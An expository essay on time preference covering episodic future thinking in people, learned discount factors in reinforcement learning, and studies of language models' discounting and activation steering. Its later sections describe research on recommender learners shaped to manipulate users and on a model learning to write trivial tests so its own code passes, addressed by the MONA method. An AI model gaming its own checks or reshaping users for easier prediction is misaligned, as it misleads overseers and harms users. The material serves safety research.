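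Adults can also start to act more patiently because they know more. Gabaix and Laibson cite a trial in which older American workers learned about the benefits of delaying their Social Security pensions. Over the next year, early retirement fell by four percentage points. The workers could have changed their behavior without caring more about their later years than before.

### Imagining what is to come

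A much quicker way to alter people's choices is to have them picture a future event in detail, which psychologists call episodic future thinking. In 2010 the neuroscientists Jan Peters and Christian Büchel offered people money now or more money later. People were more willing to wait when the later payment appeared beside a reminder of something they had planned for around that date. *Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents* (Bromberg, Lobatcheva and Peters, 2017) reports the same result in 44 people aged 13 to 16, with an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking* (Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit) pools 174 results from 48 articles and also reports an effect of 0.44, which a correction for unpublished failures didn't remove.

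This is about eight times the average effect of the educational programmes, but it may not be the same kind of change. In Bromberg and colleagues' experiment, the same teenagers were more patient in trials with reminders of future events than in trials without them. If their discount function had changed, it would have had to keep shifting back and forth during a single session. A simpler explanation is that the reminders directed their attention. The reminders may also have changed what the money seemed useful for. Someone who has just pictured a holiday in June has been reminded that they will need money then, and can value that money more without becoming more patient.

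Experiments with different kinds of imagining support the idea that attention matters. *Putting prospection into practice*, a review of methods in this field, describes an experiment where picturing future events reduced discounting more than picturing present ones did. Pleasant and neutral events worked about equally well, so a good mood is probably not the cause. In another experiment, thinking about the past made people discount past rewards less but did not change how they discounted future rewards. People seem to give more weight to whichever period they have been picturing. However, participants who have just spent several minutes picturing the future might also guess what the researcher expects, and these comparisons don't fully rule that out.

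The exercise does not always work, either. *Evaluating Future Thinking Priming Effects on Delay Discounting Among Young Adult Drinkers* reports no significant change. *Applications of episodic future thinking in patients with chronic diseases* reviews 12 studies. In one, imagining three events reduced discounting but imagining a single event did not. In another, even a week of repeated practice had no effect. The result can also depend on the measure. In *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024), when people recalled past events, discounting fell by one standard measure but not by another calculated from the same answers.

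Some evidence suggests that imagining future events affects everyday choices. *It will be worth it, in the end*, a review of such studies, mentions one in which people who had done so bought or ate fewer calories in a food court. Chen, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use*, conclude from earlier studies that the exercise can reduce discounting and substance use. They suggest that it leads people to look further ahead and makes later events seem more concrete. Either change could help people act on a concern for the future they already had, as the effort of empathy does in Noor and Takeoka's model.

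*Episodic Future Thinking as an Intervention for Alcohol Use Disorder* (Fontes, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to people choosing patience for themselves. Its 64 participants had a drinking problem and wanted to cut down or stop, but had no immediate plans for treatment. About half imagined future events, and the rest did a comparison exercise. Imagining the future reduced discounting in the short term, and people who practised it daily had fewer drinks per day. But the participants wanted to drink less rather than become more patient. They already cared about a later benefit when they signed up, as Elster would have predicted, and they were randomly assigned to the exercise that made people more patient.

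## Reinforcement learners whose discount factor is itself learned

Researchers have to infer people's patience from their choices, but they can read a reinforcement learner's discount factor, γ, directly from its program. In some systems, a second learning process adjusts γ while the agent learns its task. But γ can be a misleading measure of patience, because designers who care about distant rewards may still choose a low value, and an agent can behave more patiently than its γ suggests.

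### Low discount factors as a learning tool

An agent learns which actions are good from the rewards that follow them. Distant rewards also depend on chance and on everything the agent does in between, so they are weaker evidence about any one action. If the reward at each step varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the discounted sum of rewards has a standard deviation of 2.3 for a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and 7.1 for γ = 0.99. With the lower factor, the agent learns from a less noisy signal but gives little weight to distant rewards.

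The steadier learning signal from a lower discount factor is often worth the lost information about distant rewards. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) explain in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that factors below 1 often give better results, especially early in training, even when the designers want a long-sighted agent. It can help to start with γ = 0 and raise it only once the agent has made some progress. A designer who does this hasn't changed how much they care about distant rewards.

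In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a program predicts the total reward along a chain of ten steps. Half the steps give a reward of 0.1, and the other half give a random reward that averages zero. The program can learn a separate discount factor for each state, and the algorithm scores the program's predictions against the undiscounted total. The program learned high factors for the states with reliable rewards and low factors for the noisy ones. These factors only help the program ignore noise, whereas in the nested agents described earlier, factors that vary from state to state are part of what the agent prefers.

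### Adjusting γ by gradient

Xu and colleagues' method uses two objectives. The *inner objective* trains the agent's policy using the adjustable γ. The *outer objective* scores the trained policy using a second discount factor, γ′, which stays fixed. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent acts for a while, and the inner objective changes its parameters from θ to θ′.
2. The outer objective uses γ′ to score the new parameters on a fresh sample of experience.
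3. The algorithm calculates how a slightly different γ in the first step would have changed this score.
4. It moves γ a little in the direction that would have raised the score.

The third step uses the chain rule. If J′ is the outer score, then

dJ′/dγ = (dJ′/dθ′) · (dθ′/dγ).

The last term is the effect of γ on the parameters, and the term before it is the effect of the parameters on the score. Their product is the meta-gradient.

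Suppose an agent with γ = 0.6 chooses between 10 units of reward now and 15 one step later. It values the 15 at 9, so the inner update makes it slightly more likely to take the 10. The outer objective uses γ′ = 0.99, which makes the 15 worth 14.85. A higher γ would have made that update smaller, so the algorithm raises γ. Once γ passes 0.67, the inner updates start to favour waiting. If the designers had set γ′ to 0.6 as well, the same calculation would have lowered γ.

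The learned γ doesn't have to settle at γ′. In this example, raising γ above 0.99 would push the agent still harder towards the 15 and so improve the outer score. In a noisy task, the best γ for learning may be well below γ′. The method searches for the γ that trains the best policy, as measured using γ′. The policy doesn't judge the changes to γ, and this is the main difference from the self-modifying agents discussed earlier, which judged each change themselves.

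Xu and colleagues tested the method on 57 games for the Atari 2600 console, a common benchmark. The table gives median scores on a scale where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is a human benchmark. Games began either from positions that human players had reached or after a few idle moves.

| Start of game | Discount factor (γ if fixed, γ′ if γ is learned) | Score with fixed γ | Score with learned γ |
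|---|---|---|---|
| Human positions | 0.99 | 144% | 233% |
| Human positions | 0.995 | 212% | 268% |
| Idle moves | 0.99 | 192% | 281% |
| Idle moves | 0.995 | 257% | 276% |

Learning γ helped in every case, but tuning a fixed γ by hand achieved much of the same gain. Raising the fixed γ from 0.99 to 0.995 increased the score from 144 to 212 percent when games began from human positions. The designers still had to choose γ′, though this choice mattered less than the choice of a fixed γ. When games began with idle moves, the lower γ′ did slightly better.

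When γ changes during training, the agent's estimates of future reward soon become out of date. An agent that has learned to predict rewards over 100 steps can't immediately predict them over 1,000. Xu and colleagues gave the network the current γ as an input so that it learned estimates for a range of discount factors. Without this input, and with γ′ = 0.995, the score from human positions fell from 268 to 183 percent, which was worse than leaving γ fixed.

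### How far ahead the adjustment looks

Besides the horizon set by γ′, the outer objective has a second one, the number of policy updates over which it measures the effect of γ. The simplest version considers only the next update, but a change in γ might help only after many. Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *One Step at a Time*, examined this in Snake, a game in which a snake grows longer with each piece of fruit it collects, so it must plan further ahead to avoid hitting its own body. Their algorithm adjusted γ and three other settings.

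| Updates the algorithm looks ahead | Average final score | Noise in the meta-gradient (one update = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (settings fixed) | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |

Looking further ahead gave a better direction on average but a noisier one. Designers choose a low γ because of the same trade-off. A weighted mixture of looking one, two and three updates ahead scored 115, with much less noise than looking three ahead. These results average only three runs, and the scores for one update varied widely, so the ranking of the highest and lowest noise levels is more reliable than the ranking of the scores. The learned γ also rose as the snake became more skilled, so its horizon started short and grew longer.

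Designers still have to choose how many updates to make before taking the outer score. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) calls an outer score taken after one update "myopic" and one taken after several "non-myopic". Its algorithm adjusts the extra prediction tasks that help a trading agent learn, but not the discount factor γ.

### Agent57's menu of discount factors

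A system can also train policies with several discount factors and choose among them. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes the first deep reinforcement learner to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. The agent learns 32 policies at once in a shared architecture. Each policy has its own discount factor, between 0.99 and 0.9999, and its own exploration rate, which determines how much extra reward it gets for reaching unfamiliar situations. The effective horizons therefore range from 100 to 10,000 steps.

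Before each game, a bandit algorithm picks one of the 32 policies. A bandit algorithm balances trying out options against repeating those that have worked best. This one learns from the undiscounted game score. It considers only recent games because the policies keep changing as they learn.

The game of Skiing shows why a choice of horizons helps. The player has to ski through a series of gates as fast as possible, with a five-second penalty for each gate missed, but the reward arrives only at the end. An earlier agent, R2D2, could beat the human benchmark at Skiing with a discount factor of γ = 0.9999, but the same factor made its learning very unstable across the full set of games. Agent57 quickly picked a high factor for Skiing and usually chose a low one for Hero. In Gravitar, Beam Rider and two other games, it began with low factors and a lot of exploration, then moved to higher factors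 as it improved. Agent57 still needed 78 billion frames of play to pass the human benchmark at Skiing, because the returns over such a long horizon were so noisy.

Agent57 paired each discount factor with a particular exploration rate, so its overall results don't show how much the choice of discount factor contributed. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues isolated that contribution better by giving a version of R2D2 a bandit that chose only among discount factors. The number of games in which it beat the human benchmark rose from 52 to 54.

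Later agents needed far less training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that after a billion frames, its agent, MEME, scored about 83,700 at the game Alien, while Agent57 scored about 3,100.

### From learned factors to learned rules

Researchers have since moved from learning γ to learning the whole rule by which an agent learns. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues replaced the inner objective's discounted sum with the output of a neural network. They tested it on Catch, a game in which a paddle has to meet a falling pellet. The network received only three moves at a time, but the outer objective used the result of the whole game. The agent learned to play perfectly, which is impossible for one that considers only three moves, so the network must have learned to use the agent's predictions about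 what lay beyond them. The resulting rule has a horizon that is not set by any single γ.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* went further, with a rule that also learns what the agent should predict, but γ was still one of the rule's inputs.

In 2025, Google DeepMind released DiscoRL, a much larger system of this kind. Its learning rule is a neural network that starts out random (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). Many agents use this rule to learn, each in its own environment, and meta-gradients adjust the rule to improve their performance. A rule learned on the Atari games also worked in quite different environments, and DiscoRL outperformed many algorithms designed by people. Agents that use it make some predictions whose meaning nobody specified. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions capture events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and changes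 in how varied the agent's actions will be. Here the outer process influences both how heavily the agent discounts later events and which of them it predicts.

Researchers can now also find such rules without gradients. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several methods, including evolution and asking a language model to propose code. The language model found effective algorithms after relatively few trials, provided it started from a good one. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) combines evolution with a language model to search among complete, executable update rules. Meta-gradients are still used too, for example in *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a coefficient that controls policy updates.

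All these methods need an outer score to decide which rule is better. Goldie and colleagues note that evolutionary methods often use the agent's final return. If a learned rule has no explicit γ, the outer score is the clearest guide to how heavily the agent will learn to weight later rewards.

### When the outer score depends on the learned γ

An outer objective with a fixed γ′ is supposed to correct an agent that is too short-sighted. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, show how it can do the reverse. The agents they study have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the discounted reward still to come. The outer objective scores an action by

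r + γ′V(s′)

where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the critic's estimate for the next state. This estimate should use γ′, but existing methods took it from the inner objective's critic, which uses the learned γ. The score then applies γ′ to the first step and γ to all the later ones.

Suppose one action gives 1 unit of reward immediately and another gives 2 units 21 steps later, with γ′ = 1. The outer objective should value the 2 units at 2 whatever the agent's γ. With the shared critic, it values them as follows.

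| Learned γ | Outer value of the 2 units, shared critic | Action the outer objective favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 1 unit now |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 1 unit now |
| 0.97 | 1.09 | 2 units later |
| 0.99 | 1.64 | 2 units later |

At γ = 0.95, the 1 unit scores higher than the 2 units under the outer objective. A higher γ would push the agent towards the 2 units, so the algorithm lowers γ. This makes the 2 units worth even less to the agent, and the next adjustment lowers γ again. If γ had started at 0.97, the same faulty score would have raised it. The outer objective here tends to entrench whatever the current γ favours, as happens when a self-modifying agent judges changes by its present weights.

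Bonnet and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a task called Discounting Chain, where the agent's first action has effects much later. They set γ′ to 1, started γ at 0.95 and kept it between 0.9 and 1. They tested ordinary meta-gradients and a newer variant, bootstrapped meta-gradients, which trains the agent a little further and then uses the result as a target. They ran each method with the shared value function and with a separate one for γ′, using ten random seeds. The task is simple enough to calculate the true values, and the agents used those instead of learned estimates, so errors in learning the values can't explain the results.

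With the shared value function, both methods lowered γ and the agents settled on the short-sighted policy. With a separate value function for γ′, both methods raised γ and found the best policy. All four cases used the same nominal outer discount factor, γ′ = 1.

Bonnet and colleagues deliberately chose a starting γ that favoured the short-sighted policy, so their experiment shows that the failure can happen, and why, but not how common it is. Because γ couldn't fall below 0.9, the experiment also doesn't show how short-sighted the agents would have become without that limit.

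The effect was weaker in Snake, which the agents played on a six-by-six grid. γ started at 0.8, and the agents had to learn their value estimates. Over ten seeds, ordinary meta-gradients eventually reached the maximum score with or without the separate estimate, but with it γ rose faster and the agent learned sooner. One possible reason for the weaker effect is that the outer score in Snake could use up to five actual rewards before relying on the critic, compared with one in the chain, so the critic's short-sightedness distorted it less.

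The remedy adds little computation, because the separate estimate is a second output of the critic network. In a test with a single seed, a simpler correction, rescaling the outer scores to average zero in each batch, made them look unbiased, but they still moved γ in the wrong direction. Bonnet and colleagues did not test the second output in games with long delays, such as Skiing, where the best meta-gradient agent still scored below the human benchmark, but they think it might help there.

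### Patient behaviour at γ = 0

In the chain, the designers wanted a patient agent and got a short-sighted one. The opposite can also happen. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave learners a γ of 0, so that only the immediate reward should matter, and found that an outer loop could still make them pursue later rewards.

Designers might want a short-sighted learner so that it doesn't manipulate its users. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by understanding its users better or by making them more predictable. Changing users improves its predictions only later, so a learner that ignores the future has no incentive to do it.

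Krueger and colleagues' main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by ½ now and raises its next reward by 1, whatever it did last time. An agent that discounts geometrically should therefore cooperate if its discount factor γ is above 0.5, and always defect if γ = 0. The learner doesn't observe its previous action. It passes the test if it mostly defects.

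Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it ranks the learners by their most recent reward, replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of learners from the best 20 percent, and randomly alters every learner's learning rate. Krueger and colleagues used it to tune the learning rate, but it also copied the learners' policies. When populations were large and T was small, the learners often cooperated, although each still had a γ of 0. The populations had 10, 100 or 1,000 members, and larger ones were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner to copy.

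One explanation is that selection operates over more than one step, so it can favour learners whose earlier cooperation has improved their current reward. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps. The learners again cooperated, but only when T was greater than 1.

Population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1, so there must be another explanation as well. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is now receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Suppose every learner in a population cooperates and one switches to defecting. It gets ½ for one step, and the outer loop may copy it. But once a defector's previous action is also a defection, it gets −½ while the cooperators get 0, and the outer loop starts to replace it.

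The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. If each action were equally likely to follow either previous action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But a learner that usually repeats its last action mostly receives 0 for cooperating and −½ for defecting, so its estimates for the two actions can be about equal. With γ = 0, 10 of 30 Q-learners ended up cooperating most of the time. This required special starting conditions, including an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, and without them the learners always came to defect.

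### Moving the benefits to another learner

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, gives each learner its own copy of the environment, then moves every learner to a different copy at each step. It changes neither γ nor the outer score. When a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive in that copy gets the benefit. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, the outer loop compares the learners before any of them returns to a copy it has influenced.

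This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in most cases, and no Q-learner still cooperated most of the time. It worked less well with ten learners and selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Krueger and colleagues tested population-based training in a simulated news recommender, where showing users a type of article increases their interest in it, and users who like what they see come back more often. They ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, and applied the training every 10 steps, using prediction accuracy as the score. It made the learners accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and users' interests changed more overall. Among learners with more than 60 percent accuracy, those with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate learners without it,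 though at low accuracy they caused less.

Context swapping made little difference to these changes. The copies of the environment soon had different users, so what a learner had picked up in one copy could be wrong in the next. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it can't show how much real recommenders do so. It does show that adding an outer loop can increase the effect even when the accuracy measure and the learners' own objective stay the same.

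### Choosing the outer yardstick

The discount factor that the designers chose did not determine how patiently the agents behaved in either case. The chain agents had an outer γ′ of 1 but became short-sighted, because their scores relied on a value estimate that used another factor. Krueger and colleagues' learners became patient despite a γ of 0, because the outer loop selected them by rewards that their earlier actions had influenced. To predict how an agent will treat the future, a designer therefore has to trace how the outer score is produced, including which learner receives the later benefits.

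Population-based training favoured cooperation even though it ranked learners by their reward on a single step, because that reward depended on what the learner had done before. The length of time a score covers therefore isn't a sufficient guide to the behaviour it favours.

An algorithm could also learn γ′, but it would need another objective for evaluating γ′. The person Pettigrew describes faced a similar regress when averaging the discount factors of different selves. In reinforcement learning, designers end the regress by choosing the final objective themselves. Xu and colleagues chose a γ′ of 0.99 or 0.995 for the Atari games, while Agent57 used the undiscounted score.

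Choosing a measure is usually harder than it is in games. Agent57's measure counts every point in a game equally and ignores whatever happens after the game ends, which is harmless because the next game starts afresh. A recommender's suggestions can keep affecting its users, so its designers have to decide whether to score it over a day, a month or several years.

Some outer objectives are designed to extend across these boundaries. Xu and colleagues suggested in 2018 that γ′ could give the outer objective a longer horizon than the original task, perhaps spanning many episodes. *MAGE* (2026) trains language-model agents with one discount factor for rewards within an episode and another for later episodes, so that they learn to use early attempts to improve later ones. In a recommender, the same longer horizon could strengthen selection for programs that make users easier to predict.

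## Time preferences in language models and how training changes them

Researchers can't read a discount factor for a language model's choices from its program, so they have to infer how it weighs the future from its answers, as they do with people. Most tests use questions about sums of money that the model neither receives nor spends, so its answers may reflect what it has learned about sensible financial choices. They may not match how it acts when carrying out a long task.

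### Answers to a delay questionnaire

Psychologists often measure discounting with the Kirby questionnaire, a list of 27 choices such as $31 today or $85 in a week. They assume that people weight a reward t days away by 1/(1+kt), and they estimate the rate k from the answers. A higher k means less patience, and a reward delayed by 1/k days is worth half as much as the same reward today.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave this questionnaire to a Gemini model, a Claude model and two sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of publicly downloadable models. They also had the Qwen3 models answer in the persona of a heroin addict. The human figures come from Kirby's own research.

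| Respondent | k | Days until a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Qwen3-4B, addict persona | 0.0041 | 244 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 |
| Qwen3-8B, addict persona | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 |
| People without an addiction | 0.013 | 77 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 |

The models' discount rates (k) are one-fifth to one-eighth those of people without an addiction. The persona raised k by a factor of about 1.6, and heroin patients' rates are about twice those of other people. But 27 fixed choices can yield only a limited number of estimates, which is probably why three models have exactly the same k. A few changed answers could account for the persona's entire effect.

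A finer test of the Qwen3 models gave very different results. For each of the 27 questions, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model switched from taking the money now to waiting. Across eight combinations of model, persona and answering style, the average k ranged from 0.039 to 0.226, which makes the models less patient than people by this measure.

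Neither measure is reliable. With no persona, Qwen3-4B had a switching point for 26 of the 27 questions. Its average k was 0.076 but its median was only 0.018, so a few extreme answers raised the average a lot. Qwen3-8B had a switching point for just 8 questions, so its average leaves out most of the test. When Qwen3-4B had to explain its reasoning first, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. In the addict persona, it chose $47 now over $924 in 160 days, then agreed to wait for $925, although its stated reasons still favoured taking the $47. Qwen3-8B in the same persona chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, and described this as practice in impulse control.

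### Instructions to think ahead

A simple way to change a model's answers is to tell it to care about the future. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tried this with 12 models. They showed each model a list of eight choices between small payments at different dates, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked where it would first switch to the later payment. From the answer they calculated a discount factor, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95. They then compared the results from prompts that told the model to be "future-oriented" with those from prompts that told it to be "present-oriented".

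The largest possible difference was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both of which reason before they answer, came close to it. GPT-4o discounted the future more heavily when told to be future-oriented. Some models gave the same answer whatever the prompt, and others gave varying answers even when the prompt stayed the same.

The two responsive models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a disaster. This shows that the models understood the instructions and could play a role, but not that their preferences changed lastingly, because the next prompt could undo the change. The other models' failure may be weak evidence about current systems, since all 12 date from 2025 or earlier and the task depends on following a list correctly.

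### Default choices and deadlines

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Someone who discounts money geometrically should wait for the $100,000 if their annual discount factor is above 0.84, and for the $300,000 if it is above 0.75. The table shows how often five of the models chose the later payment when it came first in the prompt and when it came second.

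| Model | Chose later payment, early option first | Chose later payment, late option first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |

The first three models usually chose to wait, regardless of the order of the options. Haiku and Sonnet mostly picked whichever option came second, so averaging their answers would wrongly suggest that each is moderately patient. GPT-5.4 also responded to the size of the reward. It waited for the $100,000 in 62.5 percent of cases and for the larger sums every time. An agent with an annual discount factor near 0.84 and some noise in its answers would do the same.

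Other prompts set a deadline. If the money has to arrive within two years, the ten-year option is useless however patient the agent is. The strongest models chose the six-month payment at least 95 percent of the time when the deadline was one to five years away. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 did so only about half the time, and at a two-year deadline, swapping the order of the options changed its answer every time.

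Claude models always or nearly always chose the earlier payment for deadlines under ten years, then switched to the later one at exactly ten. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the models were following a simple cutoff, not reasoning about when the payment would arrive. The switch alone isn't enough to show this, because the later payment arrives after exactly ten years, so correct reasoning would produce the same pattern. Better evidence comes from deadlines of 20 and 50 years, where Haiku's and Sonnet's choices again depended on the order of the options, while Opus's did not.

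### Whether there is a discount function to change

If a model has a discount function, it should want more compensation for a longer wait. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, looked for this pattern in models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. They varied the delay d and the premium r, the percentage by which the later payment exceeded the sooner one, and fitted the probability of waiting as

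P(wait) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and is ½ at zero. The model is indifferent when the sum in brackets is zero, which means that r = −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂. For an agent that discounts, delay makes waiting less likely (b₁ is negative) and a premium makes it more likely (b₂ is positive), so the required premium rises with the delay.

Most of the models showed no such pattern. For Qwen3-4B, the required premium fell as the delay grew. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required larger premiums for longer delays whether or not it reasoned before answering. It was given the same questions as the other models, so the questions can't have caused the disorder in the others' answers. Reasoning made models more consistent on general tests of rational choice, but it didn't reliably give them an orderly trade-off between delay and reward.

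It is unclear what changing the discount function would mean for a model like Qwen3-4B. D(t) is useful only if one set of discount weights can explain many choices, and no sensible set explains this model's choices. A trainer could still make the model pick later payments more often, but that would change a tendency in its answers without changing the rate at which it trades reward against delay. The test described earlier for a real change of preference also requires a stable ranking before the change, which many models lack.

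Meier and Sprenger's human participants often changed their answers over a year but rarely contradicted themselves within a sitting. Some models, by contrast, contradict themselves when the order of the options is swapped.

These failures don't show that all language models lack a discount function. Tak and colleagues tested small and medium-sized open models, and Qwen3-8B mostly passed. GPT-5.4's response to larger rewards suggests that stronger models may weigh reward against delay more coherently, though three reward sizes and one pair of dates are too few to trace a discount curve. A model might also have a different orderly discount function for each role it plays, and an experimenter would then have to specify which role's function they were trying to change.

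### Pushing the activations towards the long term

Researchers can also alter a model's choices without changing its instructions or retraining it. As a model processes text, each of its layers updates long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, changed these numbers in Qwen3-32B while it was answering, in four steps:

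1. They took 400 questions with a short-term and a long-term answer each. For a question about planning a project, one answer was about what the team could deliver in 30 days and the other about the position it wanted in ten years.
2. They ran both answers through the model and averaged its activations over the words of each answer.
3. They subtracted the average for all the short-term answers from the average for all the long-term ones, which gave a direction in the space of activations.
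4. While the model answered new questions, they added a multiple of this direction to one layer's activations. A negative multiple pushed the model towards the short term.

Mráz and Shenk tested the method on 100 new questions of the same kind, then on a different task in which a user asks whether to take one sum now or another later. The delays ran from one hour to ten years, and the later sum was between 1 and 100 times the immediate one. For each delay, they estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be before the model recommended waiting. The table gives results for the strongest push in each direction. The last row is one divided by the row above it. This is the implied weight on later money if the model treats value as proportional to money and trusts that the payment will arrive.

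| Measure | Pushed towards short term | No push | Pushed towards long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term answers to new questions | 33.7% | 76.8% | 93.1% |
| Advice to take the later sum | 36.3% | 54.7% | 80.4% |
| Multiple needed to recommend waiting (average over delays) | 8.34 | 2.67 | 1.12 |
| Implied average weight on later money | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.89 |

A random push of the same size changed the share of long-term answers by at most 5.6 percentage points, compared with the 59.4-point difference between the first and last columns. The targeted push changed advice about money most at long delays, as a change in discounting should. If it had only made the model prefer the word "later", it should have changed advice about tomorrow as much as advice about the next decade. With a ten-year delay and the strongest short-term push, the model recommended the immediate payment in every usable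 answer, even when the later one was 100 times larger.

The push can also reverse the model's ranking, by the test used earlier for nested and shifting agents. At a delay where the average multiples apply, the model would normally recommend waiting for five times as much money. After the short-term push, it would recommend taking the smaller amount now, with no new information about the payments.

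It is harder to say exactly what changed. The short-term answers used to find the direction were often about urgent, practical matters, and the long-term ones about strategy or prevention. In one pair, the short-term answer to a system failure was to contain the damage and the long-term one was to redesign the system. The direction may therefore combine patience with calmness, abstraction or a managerial way of talking. Mráz and Shenk accept this. They argue only that time preference is part of the direction, since the effect carried over to questions about money. Those questions also asked for advice, so they measure how the model would guide someone else.

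The strongest push was between 36 and 63 percent of the activations' normal size in the test on new questions, which is large enough that it may alter other abilities. Mráz and Shenk tested one of these, planning, with 180 travel requests from the TravelPlanner benchmark. Almost none of the plans met every requirement, so they counted how many common-sense checks the plans passed. A moderate push towards the long term raised the pass rate, and a push towards the short term lowered it. The strongest long-term push also lowered it, probably because the text was becoming less coherent. These results suggest that the direction affects more than stated preferences. However, better planning isn't evidence of greater patience, since impatient travellers also want plans that work.

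Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in a similar way. Steering it towards the long term multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but slightly stronger steering made the text worse. They found that information about time horizons was easiest to read at layer 26, while steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. A researcher who could read a model's time preference from its activations would therefore not necessarily know which layers to steer.

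In both studies, the experimenters chose the change and applied it while the model ran, and the effect ended as soon as they stopped. This is like giving someone Skog's patience pill without asking. The experimenters did not ask the model, with or without the change applied, which setting it would keep.

### Comparing models with different training

The best evidence on how training changes time preferences would come from testing the same model before and after a known round of training. No published study seems to have done this for fine-tuning or for reinforcement learning on long tasks.

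The nearest comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-4B. The original can answer with or without explicit reasoning, while the later Instruct-2507 version was trained further and always answers directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that both versions chose the ten-year payment 96 to 99 percent of the time when there was no deadline. With a deadline, the original without reasoning still chose the ten-year payment in 55 percent of cases at one year, 82 percent at two years and 92 percent at five, although the money would have come too late every time. The later version stayed near 50 percent and mostly took whichever option was listed first.

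The extra training therefore seems to have changed how the model handled a time limit but not its default preference. However, the company may have changed many things between the two versions, and an increase in patience would be hard to detect with scores of 96 to 99 percent.

The discount factor used in reinforcement learning is also a poor predictor of how training will change a model's time preferences. A model trained with γ = 1 on coding tasks that last for hours learns to take early steps whose rewards come at the end of the task. It won't necessarily become more willing to wait a year for money, either for itself or on a user's behalf.

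### MONA and limits on the training horizon

Some designers want the opposite effect, a model that doesn't learn long plans its overseers can't follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a training method for this called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be in the future. Rewards from later steps don't reinforce earlier actions, which is like setting γ to 0 between steps. The agent can still learn actions with delayed benefits, but only if the overseer can foresee those benefits.

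One experiment used a two-step programming task. A language model first wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and was rewarded for passing its own tests. Suppose that thorough tests lead to a later reward of 0.6 and trivial ones to a reward of 1. Under ordinary training, the model learns to write trivial tests because they make the second step easier. Under MONA, the only reward for the first step is the overseer's approval. If that is 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.2 for trivial ones, the model learns to write thorough tests regardless of the later reward.

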